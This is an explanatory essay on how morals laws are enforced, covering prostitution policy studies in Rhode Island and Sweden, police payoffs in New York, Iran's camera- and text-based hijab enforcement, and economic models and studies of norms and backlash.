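In 1980 legislators in Rhode Island wanted to clear prostitutes from the streets of a Providence neighbourhood. They reduced street solicitation from a felony to a lesser offence so that cases would move faster through the courts. They also deleted the words that made prostitution itself a crime, though several later said they had not meant to. The police kept arresting massage parlour workers under the law against soliciting, and prosecutors repeatedly dropped the charges. In 2003, after a series of raids called Operation Rubdown, prosecutors took a case to court and lost. Selling sex indoors stayed legal until the state banned it in November 2009.

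In *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, a paper circulated in 2014, Cunningham and Shah first checked that the ruling had changed the market. Massage parlours placed about six advertisements a week in a Providence newspaper before the ruling and more than twelve afterwards, while restaurant advertising barely changed. Prices for indoor sex fell by about 15 per cent. They then estimated that between 2004 and 2009 decriminalisation prevented 824 reported rapes, a fall of 31 per cent, and 1,035 cases of gonorrhoea in women, a fall of 39 per cent. The article they published in 2018 gives similar figures.

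No single state resembles Rhode Island closely, so they built an artificial one from a weighted average of others, a method known as synthetic control. For rape, the estimate in each year is

effect = Rhode Island − (0.60 × South Dakota + 0.24 × Idaho + 0.16 × Iowa)

They chose the weights so that the weighted average matched Rhode Island as closely as possible before 2003. They then did the same for other states, as if each had changed its law in 2003. Of the 42 states, only Arkansas diverged from its weighted average more than Rhode Island did, relative to how closely each state had matched its average before 2003. A result that extreme would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

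*Does the Decriminalization of Prostitution Reduce Rape and Sexually Transmitted Disease?* (Lachapelle, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) objects that the law changed in 1980, so a study that starts in 2003 leaves out 23 years of legal indoor prostitution. The statute did change in 1980, but prostitution arrests fell and advertising rose after the 2003 ruling, which suggests that practice changed then.

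Their objection to the rape figures is more damaging. Rhode Island recorded 39.3 rapes per 100,000 people in 2001, 36.9 in 2002, 49.9 in 2003 and 29.9 in 2004. The 2004 rate was 40 per cent below the 2003 rate, but 22 per cent below the average for 2001 and 2002. Cunningham and Shah averaged neighbouring years and used data going back to 1960, which reduces but does not remove the influence of one unusual year.

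Lachapelle and colleagues also point out that chlamydia, another sexually transmitted infection, kept rising. This objection is weaker, because Cunningham and Shah had found in a national survey that prostitution was associated with gonorrhoea but not with chlamydia. One of the critics sits on the board of a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, but a supporter of decriminalisation also called the study "deeply flawed" in Reason's *No, Rhode Island Didn't 'Accidentally' Decriminalize Prostitution*.

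The gonorrhoea result has held up better. *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (2017) applied a different statistical test to the same data and found little or no clear effect in the first three years, then a significant fall. The delay is plausible because local newspapers did not report the change until 2005, but it also leaves more time for something else to have caused the fall.

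Nobody has established how the law could have reduced rape so much. Safer conditions for sex workers can't explain a drop that large, because sex workers make up a small share of reported victims. Cunningham and Shah suggest that some violent men bought sex instead of committing rape, but they call this speculative. The evidence is strong that the indoor market grew, fairly good that gonorrhoea fell, and weak that rape fell by a third.

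### Punishing only the buyer

Since January 1999 Sweden has punished people who buy sex but not those who sell it, and France adopted a similar law in 2016. Supporters of these laws regard the seller as the person harmed, so the purchase would fall within Mill's harm principle even when she consents. They also expect traffickers to earn less if fewer people buy sex. A seller can report a violent client without confessing to an offence, though she may lose other clients if the police start watching the place where she works.

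In *Does banning the purchase of sex increase cases of rape?*, Adema, Folke and Rickne summarise a 2010 official Swedish review that supports much of this case. The review found that street prostitution had fallen sharply, that online prostitution had grown more slowly than it otherwise would have, and that the law had kept international criminal networks from establishing themselves. It did not find that the trade had gone underground and become more dangerous for women. Cameron and colleagues cite other, largely qualitative research suggesting that the street trade fell immediately but has since returned.

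Sweden's law took effect everywhere on the same day, so researchers cannot compare regions with and without it. It is also unclear how the law would have deterred buyers at first. The authorities issued only ten fines in 1999, and Adema and colleagues put the expected cost to a buyer at about a tenth of an American cent. If demand did fall that year, public disapproval or the fear of exposure must have caused most of the drop.

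*The Flawed Analysis of Decriminalized Prostitution in Rhode Island* (2014) cites a study by Cho and colleagues, which found that countries with legal prostitution report larger inflows of trafficked people on average. This fits the argument that a larger market attracts more traffickers. But reported inflows also depend on how hard officials look for trafficking, and comparing legal with illegal prostitution does not isolate the effect of punishing only buyers.

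Opponents of the Swedish law have had a worse setback. In 2024 the economist Riccardo Ciacci published a study claiming that the ban had raised reported rapes by as much as 62 per cent. The journal retracted it in June 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026). Ciacci's model included a marker for the period after the ban and separate adjustments for every month and year. These overlapped so completely that the software dropped some of them, including the one for December. Adema and colleagues showed that in the full sample the supposed effect of the ban was a difference between January and December.

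Investigators found no misconduct, and Ciacci disputes the retraction and still believes that the conclusion holds. Adema, Folke and Rickne (2026), in *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape*, found errors behind every large estimate in both the original study and a follow-up. The part of Cameron and colleagues' background discussion that cited an early version of Ciacci's work no longer stands. Reported rapes in Sweden were roughly level around the time of the reform. That is good reason to doubt that the ban caused a large increase, but it is little help in judging whether the ban reduced the buying of sex.

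### How a payoff becomes regular

In 1971 a commission chaired by the lawyer Whitman Knapp held public hearings on police corruption in New York. Its chief witness was William Phillips, a patrolman with fourteen years' service. After an undercover agent caught him taking bribes, he had worked for the commission with a hidden transmitter. Much of his evidence concerned plainclothesmen, officers out of uniform who mainly policed gambling, prostitution and illegal alcohol. The larger sums came from gambling, but these officers had the same power over brothels.

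New York officers called a regular payoff a "pad" and a single bribe a "score". *Knapp Commission Hearings; 4th Day* (1971), a radio broadcast in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, describes how Phillips tried to set up a pad. He pretended to have a friend who wanted to open a dice game. A bar owner with police connections put him in touch with several patrolmen, and they began negotiating a price for leaving the game alone.

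Once the parties had agreed, the operator paid every month, and the officers on the pad split the money equally, each receiving $400 to $1,500 a month depending on the area. The commission's report, quoted in McCarthy's *A Police Administrator Looks at Police Corruption*, adds that a new plainclothesman waited about two months for his first share while colleagues checked that he was reliable. He received two months' extra money when he left the division. Cautious senior officers used a collector, or "bagman". One man who managed a pad in Brooklyn set fire to his own car and told the others that their $10,000 had burned inside it.

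The arrangement lasts because it suits both sides. If the police could raid a brothel every month, and each raid cost the keeper $3,000 in fines and lost business, she would gain by paying any smaller monthly bribe. A bribe of $2,400 would give six officers $400 each, and they would give up only an arrest that nobody had asked them to make. The keeper can't easily report the officers, because she would have to admit to running a brothel.

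A pad also gives the police a reason to want more crime. Phillips said officers admired colleagues who brought in new business and encouraged illegal gambling to open in their area. Officers moved honest plainclothesmen out because they could not trust them. McCarthy, who became a deputy commissioner in New York in 1971, observed that even corrupt departments needed some honest officers to make arrests that showed operators how expensive it was to go without protection.

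The police commissioner called Phillips a "rogue cop", and Phillips had good reason to please the people who had caught him. But he had recorded many of his conversations, and McCarthy, who had no such motive, thought the commission was right that corruption was widespread. EBSCO's *Knapp Commission* explains that the commission's report distinguished "meat-eaters", who went looking for bribes, from "grass-eaters", who accepted what they were offered. McCarthy objected only to the commission's criticism of honest officers for keeping silent, since the department gave them no workable way to expose a colleague. He wrote that nobody had ever approached him about a bribe in his 27 years on the force.

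### The ban and the officer

Officers can demand sex as well as money. Cunningham and Shah cite 2007 research by Levitt and Venkatesh, which found that police officers commonly demanded sex from prostitutes in return for not arresting them. Another study they cite found that only 34 per cent of prostitutes who had suffered violence from clients reported it to the police. Because prostitution is banned, an officer can arrest a woman or decide what she must do to avoid arrest. The constables of Cripplegate had the same power over London prostitutes in 1706, and Prohibition agents later had it over bootleggers.

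Corrupt officers can extort money without a morals offence. Phillips described how detectives held a man suspected of assaulting a restaurant's head waiter. The witnesses were too frightened to identify him, but the detectives claimed they had, and his friends paid $3,000 to have him released. Legal businesses also paid the police. After a fight in a bar, an officer might take money to make his arrests on the pavement, because an arrest inside could endanger the owner's liquor licence. So legalising brothels under a strict licensing system might still leave the police with opportunities to take bribes. But if brothels themselves are illegal, the police have grounds to raid one every day it is open, whereas the bar owner had to worry only when there was trouble.

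The infections in Malang had a different cause. Women lost their condoms and health checks because the ban forced sites that health workers could once visit openly to operate in secret. Cameron and colleagues report police raids and penalties there, but their explanation does not depend on officers taking bribes. An automated enforcer that could not be bribed would have done the same damage. The ban itself makes it hard for health organisations to reach the women, Cameron and colleagues reply to people who suggest keeping it and supplying condoms anyway.

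Better management can reduce bribery while a ban stays in place. McCarthy thought this required honest leaders who were determined to have honest subordinates and willing to accept the consequences. The Rhode Island judge's ruling removed most of the police's power over indoor sex workers, but police could still arrest women who worked on the street.

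## Iran's compulsory headscarf, from street patrols to cameras

New York's plainclothesmen could sell protection because each decided whom to arrest. Iran has tried to rely less on street officers to enforce a morals offence. Its law requires women in public to cover their hair and wear loose clothing, a standard of dress called hijab. Since the protests of 2022, the police have increasingly used cameras, number plates and phone records to find women who break the law, and automatic text messages to warn them. The police can now warn more women than any patrol could, yet many more women go bareheaded than before.

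### From decree to patrol

Iran's rulers have both banned and required head coverings for women within living memory. In 1936 the monarch Reza Shah banned the veil, and his police pulled it off women in the street. After the 1979 revolution, the clergy made it compulsory in stages. In March 1979 the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, called for hijab in government offices, but thousands of women marched in protest and the government backed down. It imposed the headscarf on public employees in 1980. Under a 1983 law, any woman who appeared in public without hijab could receive up to 74 lashes, and the 1996 penal code set a penalty of ten days to two months in prison or a fine. Neither law specified how much hair a scarf had to cover.

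Officers therefore had to judge each case. From about 2006 this was the job of the Guidance Patrol, often called the morality police. Saudi Arabia and Afghanistan have also had morality police. In Iran, the patrol's officers stopped women in the street and fined or arrested some of them. AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) describes how, over about a decade, many women responded by testing the limits, moving their scarves back to show more hair and wearing closer-fitting clothes.

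The official strategy was already changing before the protests. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025) traces this change through three resolutions of a state council on culture. The first, in 1998, focused on promoting hijab as a value. By 2019 the council wanted modern technology, statistics and security reports, and it moved responsibility from the culture ministry to the interior ministry.

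In September 2022 the Guidance Patrol arrested Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly. She died in custody on 16 September. The authorities blamed an existing illness, but a United Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that violence in custody had caused her death. Women led the protests that followed, and some burned their scarves. Security forces killed more than 500 people. The authorities then eased street enforcement to keep the peace and turned to methods that did not require officers to seize women in public.

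### From a bare head to a text message

A patrol officer can see that a woman's hair is uncovered, but he has to stop her to find out who she is. The new system is meant to identify her without stopping her. This is easiest if she is in a car, because the number plate leads to the registered owner and the owner's phone.

The UN mission obtained a copy of Nazer, the police app for reporting women without a headscarf. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), police officers and members of the public vetted by the authorities use the app to enter a car's number plate and the place, date and time. The app flags the car to the police and immediately texts its owner a warning that the police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. An update in September 2024 extended the app to women in taxis, ambulances and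 public transport.

Like the informers of 1690s London, Nazer's users seldom have to face the people they accuse. A magistrate had to question the London informers on oath, but a Nazer report triggers a warning at once. The media historian Emily Blout quotes one message to a driver for Snapp, a ride-hailing service. It gave the place and minute of the alleged offence and said that if he let it happen again, "your car will be automatically impounded for 15 days".

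The police can use an IMSI-catcher to help identify a woman on foot, who has no number plate but probably carries a phone. The device imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their SIM card numbers. A database called SHAHKAR links each SIM card to a national identity number, and other databases hold family and court records. The IMSI-catcher picks up every phone in range, including those of women wearing headscarves, so to single out one woman the police also need camera footage, an officer watching or a reader for the chip in her identity card.

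Blout describes a woman who walked through the main square of Isfahan with her scarf around her neck. Within fifteen minutes she received a text telling her to correct her clothing. Her father had received one too, and he called to scold her. The woman is a composite of two people whom a human rights group interviewed.

The authorities also get footage from shops and banks. Under a scheme called SAPTAM, they approve the security cameras in shops and other businesses and store footage where the police can access it. In April 2024 the government flew drones over Tehran and southern Iran to look for women without headscarves.

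### How much the cameras recognise

Iranian officials have often said that cameras would identify women by their faces and penalise them automatically. But the UN mission's written report of March 2025 mentions only one site, the entrance gate of Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran, where the authorities had "reportedly" installed facial recognition software. Shaheen Sardar Ali, a member of the mission, went further in public. According to *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*, she spoke of the "chilling" growth of surveillance through apps, drones and facial recognition.

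Nine months later, Holistic Resilience judged that full facial recognition was still technically out of reach. It found signs of limited trials in places such as metro stations and shopping centres, but no national network. In a 2025 campaign in Tehran, Mashhad, Shiraz and Isfahan, the authorities identified women through number plates, ownership records, phone data and the civil registry. Blout believes facial recognition has spread widely since 2022, and points to an Iranian video surveillance program, exposed by hackers in 2023, that can recognise faces.

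These accounts are compatible if the software exists and works in a few places. A university gate is one of the easier places, since students pass through it one at a time and the university has their photographs. In a street, the software would have to compare each face with those of tens of millions of people. If it checked 100,000 bareheaded women a day and misidentified one in a hundred, it would send 1,000 warnings a day to the wrong women. It would also have to classify loose scarves as legal or illegal under a rule that the penal code never defined.

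Officials had a reason to exaggerate, because deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. A woman who thinks every camera can identify her may cover her hair in front of one that only counts traffic.

### Many warnings, few punishments

The available figures suggest that the authorities have issued far more warnings than punishments.

| Period | Measure | Number | Source |
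|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of 2023 | Text messages sent | 1 million | Blout |
| Same three months | Cars confiscated | 2,000 | Blout |
| Same three months | Repeat offenders referred to the judiciary | over 4,000 | Blout |
| 2024 | Women arrested in one national campaign | at least 618 | UN Human Rights Council |

The 2023 figures come from the authorities, who wanted to look formidable, but even they reported only one confiscated car for every 500 messages. The risk for each owner was higher than one in 500, because some owners must have received several messages, and some confiscations may have come later. Still, a woman who received a warning had good reason to expect that nothing more would happen.

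Later figures look similar. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites an official count of more than 97,500 public warnings during the New Year holiday of 2025. If three million women had gone out bareheaded once a day for two weeks, they would have broken the rule 42 million times, or about 430 times for each warning.

Punishment could be severe. In 2024, a campaign called the Noor plan sent police across the country to confront unveiled women. Courts fined most of those they convicted, sometimes on the basis of police photographs, and sentenced some to flogging. Roshnak Alishah had posted a video in which she confronted, with her hair uncovered, a motorcyclist who had assaulted her. In November 2024 the authorities gave her 14 lashes for "disturbing public chastity". She was a complainant, but making the assault public exposed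 her to punishment for a morals offence.

The authorities also penalised people who had not broken the dress code. They closed at least 50 cafes, restaurants and other businesses between June and October 2025 for serving unveiled women. Many Snapp drivers refuse to carry unveiled women because they could lose their cars. A cafe owner or driver who fears for his income will watch his customers without the state paying him to do it. But the penalties also give him a reason to resent a rule he might otherwise have ignored.

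### What Iranians think of the rule

Iranian opinion was moving against the compulsory headscarf well before cameras were used to enforce it, according to surveys published in 2018 by the research centre of the president's office. The share of Iranians who called women's dress a private matter rose from about 34 per cent in 2006 to 49 per cent in 2014. President Hassan Rouhani, whose office released the figures, favoured a softer policy, but people answering an official survey had more reason to hide opposition to the law than to invent it.

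The University of Maryland has asked a different question since 2023, so its results do not continue the earlier series. Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025), in *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, report telephone interviews with 1,000 Iranians in September and October 2025, a few months after Israel's attack on Iran that June. They offered three positions:

| Position | Share |
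|---|---|
| Women should have more liberty in dress, and nobody should confront them | 21% |
| Women should wear hijab, but it is better not to confront those who do not | 44% |
| Women should wear hijab, and those who do not should face confrontation | 30% |

Opposition to confronting unveiled women rose from 55 per cent in March 2024 to 65 per cent, while support fell from 42 to 30 per cent. Yet 74 per cent still said that women should wear hijab, so many people shared the state's belief in hijab but opposed its way of enforcing it.

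Hard-line politicians could cite the 74 per cent as the kind of common morality that Devlin thought the law may defend. But a policy with 30 per cent support would almost always fail his test, which requires twelve jurors to agree. Support for confrontation was strongest, at 64 per cent, among people who wanted policymakers to take religious teachings into account "a lot". Among those who answered "somewhat", it was 15 per cent.

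All these percentages may be biased. The interviewers called only landlines, so they missed mobile-only households, which are probably younger on average. About half of the eligible people did not take part, and Iranians may hesitate to criticise the authorities to a stranger on the phone.

Gallagher and her colleagues measured that hesitation with a list experiment. In the standard version, half the respondents hear a list of harmless statements, and the other half hear the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.45, about 45 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, but no respondent has revealed whether they do. Asked directly, 52 per cent of respondents said they trusted the authorities. Two list experiments put the share at 44 and 47 per cent, so fear or politeness had added between 5 and 8 points. If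 answers about hijab were similarly biased, 70 to 73 per cent would oppose confrontation.

An online survey in 2020 by GAMAAN, a research group in the Netherlands, found that 72 per cent of Iranians opposed compulsory hijab. Its respondents chose to take part and had internet access, so it probably overstated opposition. The two surveys used different questions, but in both a clear majority opposed coercion.

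It is harder to say whether enforcement caused the change in opinion, because the rule applies across the whole country and researchers have no region without it for comparison. Iranians have also become more educated and more urban, and have seen other ways of living on satellite television and the internet. Anger about the economy may have discredited the clergy's other policies. In the Maryland series, the share who wanted religious teachings to count for a lot in policy fell from 47 per cent in 2018 to 38 per cent in 2025, the lowest recorded.

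The ten-point rise in opposition to confrontation after March 2024 is consistent with backlash against the Noor plan, which began that April. But Iranians also elected a president who had promised milder enforcement, and then went through a war that may have changed how they saw the policy. About 53 per cent thought that Israel had definitely or probably attacked partly because it believed Iran's security services were preoccupied with social issues such as hijab, though people who already disliked the patrols may have been more willing to blame them for the attack.

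### A suspended law and a partial retreat

Parliament responded to the protests with a harsher law on "hijab and chastity", which provided for up to ten years in prison and fines of up to the equivalent of $12,000. The UN mission warned that some women could face the death penalty under a clause on "corruption on earth". The government replied that the clause concerned centres of prostitution, not hijab. The law also required the police to use cameras, artificial intelligence and reports from citizens, and it made hijab a condition of hiring and promotion.

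The law was due to take effect on 13 December 2024. The next day, Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced that it had suspended it for further review. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had campaigned on easing enforcement, had still not signed it by March 2026. In October 2025 Mohammad Reza Bahonar, a member of a council that advises the supreme leader, infuriated hard-liners by saying there was essentially "no compulsory hijab law in force". His statement described practice in the large cities more accurately than it described the law, since the older penalties were still law.

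More women in those cities were going without a headscarf well before the war of 2026. RFE/RL's *Iran's Streets 'Transformed' As More Women Shun The Mandatory Hijab* drew on interviews with twelve women in seven cities that autumn. The journalist Zeinab Rahimi recalled that after the 2022 protests, unveiled women had kept a scarf on their shoulders or in a bag in case the police approached. Now many no longer carried one. In Yasuj, a smaller city in the south-west, a woman said that far fewer women went bareheaded than in Tehran. Officials were still promising more enforcement, including 80,000 trained volunteers in Tehran.

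In January 2026 security forces killed thousands of people while crushing protests that had begun over the economy. On 28 February the United States and Israel started a new bombing campaign, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reports that by the summer the patrols had largely disappeared from the streets. State television had shown unveiled women. Mansoureh Shojaee, a women's rights activist based in Europe, thought the government was using these women to suggest that it would tolerate uncovered hair from women who accepted its policies.

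Then some officials tried to reverse the change. *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026) describes how the dispute revived as the leadership was changing. In August the authorities announced a court for "moral security" in Tehran, to deal with dress and social media. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* cites BBC Persian for the return of the morality police and more harassment of women in the street. *South Khorasan Prosecutor Reports Sealing Businesses Over Mandatory Hijab* (NCRI Women Committee, 2026) says a prosecutor in that eastern province reported sealed businesses, 28 impounded motorcycles and 70 flagged cars. The committee belongs to an exiled opposition movement, but the figures come from the prosecutor.

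By mid-September the authorities had briefly closed some Tehran cafes, but AP found that the effort had not spread. In November they targeted a central Tehran street known for its bookshops and cafes. After a series of closures there, the judiciary said on 10 November that it had arrested several people for encouraging women to defy the rules, according to Iran International's *Iran arrests several in hijab crackdown on popular Tehran street* (2026). Three days later, AFP's *Iranian women defy restrictions to embrace clothing freedom* (2026) described women in the city wearing crop tops and short skirts. Hijab remained compulsory, and one member of parliament called claims that the state had abandoned the law "entirely false".

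### Why identifying women was not enough

Cameras are most useful against offences that people can hide. A bare head in a busy street was never hidden, and any officer nearby could see it. The new technology told the authorities who the woman was, but they still had to punish her, and there was a limit to how many women they could punish. The risk to each woman is roughly

p = K ÷ N

where K is the number of women whom the authorities can punish in a week and N is the number who go unveiled. If K is 1,000 and 10,000 women go unveiled, each runs a risk of 10 per cent. If a million do, the risk is 0.1 per cent. Every woman who takes off her scarf makes it a little safer for the others. A journalist explained to Blout why the authorities hesitated to make mass arrests: "There are just too many of them."

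A 57-year-old jewellery shop worker in Tehran told AFP that she went without a scarf where she saw other women doing so, and put one on where people expected it. If many women behave like her, the same police force can be frightening one year and almost powerless in another. But if enough women covered their hair again, the authorities could concentrate on the rest, so the present freedom may be less secure than it looks.

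Automation has increased the number of warnings much more than the number of punishments. Sending a text costs almost nothing, but impounding a car takes a police officer and somewhere to put it, and a prosecution takes a court. The state could in principle remove that limit, for example by taking fines straight from bank accounts, and some of the databases it would need already exist. But Iran's leaders were unwilling to punish everyone they could already identify.

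Their main reason was fear of another uprising. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, a politician and the father-in-law of the new supreme leader, said in September 2026 that the authorities could not tackle the headscarf as they should "because of wartime conditions". The new head of the Basij, a volunteer militia that helps enforce the dress code, told his commanders to handle the issue without harming internal cohesion. The leadership had suspended the new law more than a year before the war began, so the war cannot be the whole explanation. One arrest in 2022 had led to months of protest, and officials had to weigh the risk of more protests whenever they considered a crackdown. Software could not have removed that risk, because the protesters objected to the rule as well as to the officers who enforced it.

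The surveillance did have some effect. Rahimi said in 2025 that a significant number of women still wore scarves because they feared punishment. A Tehran shopkeeper who sells crop tops told AFP that she kept long coats in her window to avoid trouble. Without the cameras and messages, more women might have gone bareheaded sooner. Nobody has published a reliable count of unveiled women, and reporters see more of Tehran than of small towns.

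Compliance with the headscarf rule has lasted best in places where someone controls the entrance. Officers at the Imam Reza shrine in Mashhad still tell women to cover their hair, and so do staff at many government offices. A mother of two told RFE/RL that when she visited a finance office bareheaded, an employee asked her to put on a scarf until she was past the entrance and told her, "You can remove it when you leave."

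## Why some enforcement worked and some backfired

The results of enforcement varied widely across the six historical cases, and sometimes within a single case, as between Iran's government offices and its streets. The table compares four things that might explain why.

| Case | Complainants | Local support for the rule | Demand for what it forbade | How enforcers were rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
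| Church courts | Often in quarrels, seldom for dancing or sex | Strong in Geneva once opponents had left | Strong for sex, weaker for swearing | Church or civic office, no share of fines | Less swearing and Catholic worship, much less effect on sex |
| London societies | Seldom | Divided; judges and crowds often hostile | Strong for drink and prostitution | Some salaries, many unpaid, some bribes | Little sign of less vice; societies gone by 1738 |
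| Atlantic slave trade | Captives, who could seldom report | Strong in Britain, weak in Brazil before 1850 | Very strong | Bounty for each captive rescued | Total trade fell sharply only after Brazil enforced its ban |
| Prohibition | Few | Broad at first, weak in big cities | Strong | Low pay, large bribes | Less drinking, more corruption, then repeal |
| Sex trade | Few | Mixed | Persistent | Pay, plus regular payoffs in New York | In Malang, more infection and a trade that recovered |
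| Iran's headscarf rule | Almost none | Most favour hijab, few favour confrontation | Strong in large cities | Official posts; businesses punished for not helping | Widespread defiance |

Local support matches the results best, though six cases can't prove what causes success. Having complainants was not enough, since the slave trade had hundreds of them on every ship and continued until Brazilian officials turned against it. Strong demand didn't guarantee failure, because planters wanted slaves as badly as drinkers wanted whisky and the trade still ended. The enforcers' rewards seem to have affected corruption more than obedience.

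### Laws that most people break

In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson built a model that helps explain why local support matters so much. They start from the fact that the authorities see few offences themselves, citing a 2014 survey of workplace fraud in which tips first exposed 42 per cent of cases and law enforcement agencies only 2 per cent.

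In the model, each person has a preferred level of some conduct, such as how much income to hide from the tax office. He chooses a level and then meets a partner at random. He dislikes departing from his own preference, dislikes behaving differently from his partner, and suffers if the partner's conduct is harmful. The law sets a maximum level. If someone exceeds it, the authorities may notice. If they don't, his partner can report him, but only if the partner obeys the law, because an investigation would expose the partner's violations too. Anyone caught breaking the law pays a fine and must reduce his level to the legal maximum.

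The chance of catching a law-breaker is therefore

p = e + (1 − e) × s

where e is the chance that the authorities notice unaided and s is the share of people who obey. Suppose that e is 5 per cent. If nine people in ten obey, p is about 90 per cent, but if only one in ten obeys, it is about 15 per cent. So the same law, with the same police and the same fine, can settle into very different outcomes. Everyone may obey because everyone else would report them, or many may break the law because few would. Only a large enough fine rules out the second outcome.

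If a government makes the law stricter, some people who used to obey start breaking it, and they can no longer report anyone. A higher fine reduces the number of law-breakers, but those who remain commit more serious violations because they now expect to deal with more extreme partners.

An invented town shows why the speed of change matters. Its residents drink between 0 and 10 glasses a week, spread evenly across that range, and the council wants a limit of 3. For a resident, giving up a glass he is used to is as bad as losing £10. The fine for exceeding the limit is £50. One neighbour, chosen at random for each resident, sees how much he drinks, but can report him only if that neighbour kept within the new limit the year before.

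If the council imposes the limit at once, only 30 per cent of residents can report anyone, so the expected fine is £15. Anyone used to more than four and a half glasses would rather risk the fine, and 55 per cent break the law in the first year. The number of possible informers then grows and more people obey, but this stops at 60 per cent, because the expected fine is then £30 and the remaining 40 per cent would lose more than that by obeying.

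Now suppose the council lowers the limit by one glass a year. In the first year the limit is 9, and 90 per cent of residents can report. The heaviest drinkers face an expected fine of £45 if they keep a glass worth £10, so they give it up and get used to nine. In the seventh year, when the limit drops from 4 to 3, only 30 per cent can report, but the expected fine of £15 is still more than the £10 the glass is worth, so everyone ends up within the limit.

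This works only because the residents get used to drinking less. Acemoglu and Jackson (2014) rely instead on people's wish to fit in, and they prove their result for a society in which that wish far outweighs private taste. In their model, everyone breaks a much stricter law at first, and some people never stop. They give smoking rules as a real example of gradual change, since governments banned smoking in restaurants and cinemas before offices. Gradual tightening probably suits habits and fashions better than addiction or sex, where desire may not shrink along with the limit.

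The model also explains why complainants matter. A stricter law increases law-breaking when a partner's conduct does little harm, but reduces it when the conduct does enough harm that people obey the law so they can report the partner. People who break one law become less willing to report breaches of another. The New York brothel keeper who couldn't report a corrupt officer was in a similar position. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest that harsh laws against minor drug offences can make laws against theft or gangs ineffective in the same neighbourhoods.

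Federal civil rights law, one of their own examples, does not fit well with the advice to go slowly. It conflicted sharply with white custom in the American South, yet it changed that custom quickly, probably in part because it had millions of potential complainants and enforcers who did not depend on local approval. Cameras can also raise e without anyone's cooperation, although in Iran the authorities still could not punish everyone they identified.

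### Two bans in schools

Enforcement can also move convictions in the wrong direction. After the First World War, several American states barred German from their schools, including church schools, to make immigrants' children more American. *Backlash* (Fouka, 2016) tested whether the bans had that effect.

Fouka compared Indiana and Ohio, which passed laws aimed specifically at German, with their neighbours Michigan and Kentucky, which did not. She used later census and army records to trace people who had lived near the state borders. She measured how much people young enough to have been at school under the ban differed from older people from the same states, then checked whether the same age groups differed as much in the states without one.

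The ban made children of German immigrants 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their group and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more distinctively German names, a shift Fouka compares to choosing Adelbert over Ted.

The backlash was weaker, or even reversed, among people with only one German parent. It was stronger in counties with fewer Germans and more Lutherans, whose church ran many German-language schools. Fouka argues that parents made up at home for what the school no longer taught, and tried hardest where their children would meet few other Germans.

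Yet the ban did achieve its narrow purpose of removing German from classrooms. Most church schools did not bring it back even after the Supreme Court struck down such laws for private schools in 1923. But many of the children taught under the ban became more attached to the culture it was meant to weaken.

Another study, by Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer, looked at English-only school laws and immigrant children more generally. It found very little average effect on fluency, schooling or army service, according to SIOE, a society for economists who study institutions. The two results are compatible, because the average effect across all immigrants can be small even if the group with the most to lose reacts strongly. Army service is also a poorer measure of loyalty than volunteering, since many soldiers were conscripts. Fouka (2023) lists nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century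 Catalonia as places where language policy in schools did make people more alike.

The evidence on headscarves in French schools is more divided. A 2004 law banned conspicuous religious symbols there, which affected Muslim girls most. *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West* (Abdelgadir and Fouka, 2020) compared Muslim with non-Muslim women, and women who were at school under the ban with those who had left before it. According to the Economic Research Forum's *France's headscarf ban* (2019), Muslim girls already lagged behind other girls in secondary schooling, and the ban more than doubled the gap. The affected women were also less likely to join the labour force later.

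The affected women also perceived more discrimination. They identified more strongly with both their religion and France, which simple backlash doesn't explain. The lost schooling is better described as a harm the rule did to the girls it was supposed to help.

*Effects of Banning the Veil in French Schools*, by Éric Maurin and Nicolás Navarrete Hernandez in *Economic Policy*, found instead that the veil ban coincided with an improvement. It gives more weight to a 1994 ministerial circular that had already asked schools to exclude veils, so the two studies disagree partly about when the ban began. Until someone reconciles them, the French case is weaker evidence of harm than the German case is of backlash.

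### Misjudging the neighbours in Saudi Arabia

For decades, Saudi Arabia's religious police patrolled streets and shopping centres to make people dress modestly, shops close at prayer times, and unrelated men and women stay apart. In April 2016 the cabinet took away their power to chase or arrest people or demand identification, and told them to report suspected offences to the ordinary police. By the summer of 2018 the kingdom had reopened cinemas and allowed women to drive.

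The patrols had therefore maintained outward compliance for a generation without bringing down the state. The speed of the change afterwards suggests many people had complied without conviction. But at the same time the government was dropping other restrictions and jailing both conservative clerics and women's rights activists, so nobody can isolate the effect of curbing the patrols.

A rule can also survive because people misjudge how many others believe in it. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, a decision over which custom gave husbands great influence. In private, 87 per cent said yes, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room felt the same.

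The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men told the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. A few months later, about 16 per cent of the wives of men told the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. Employment had not clearly risen by then.

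People in Acemoglu and Jackson's model correctly predict how others will behave, but the men in Riyadh did not. Each could hold back out of respect for an opinion that few of them held. Punishing public criticism of a rule probably makes such mistakes more common, because people who disagree with the rule keep quiet. Their silence can also make a rule look secure shortly before it collapses.

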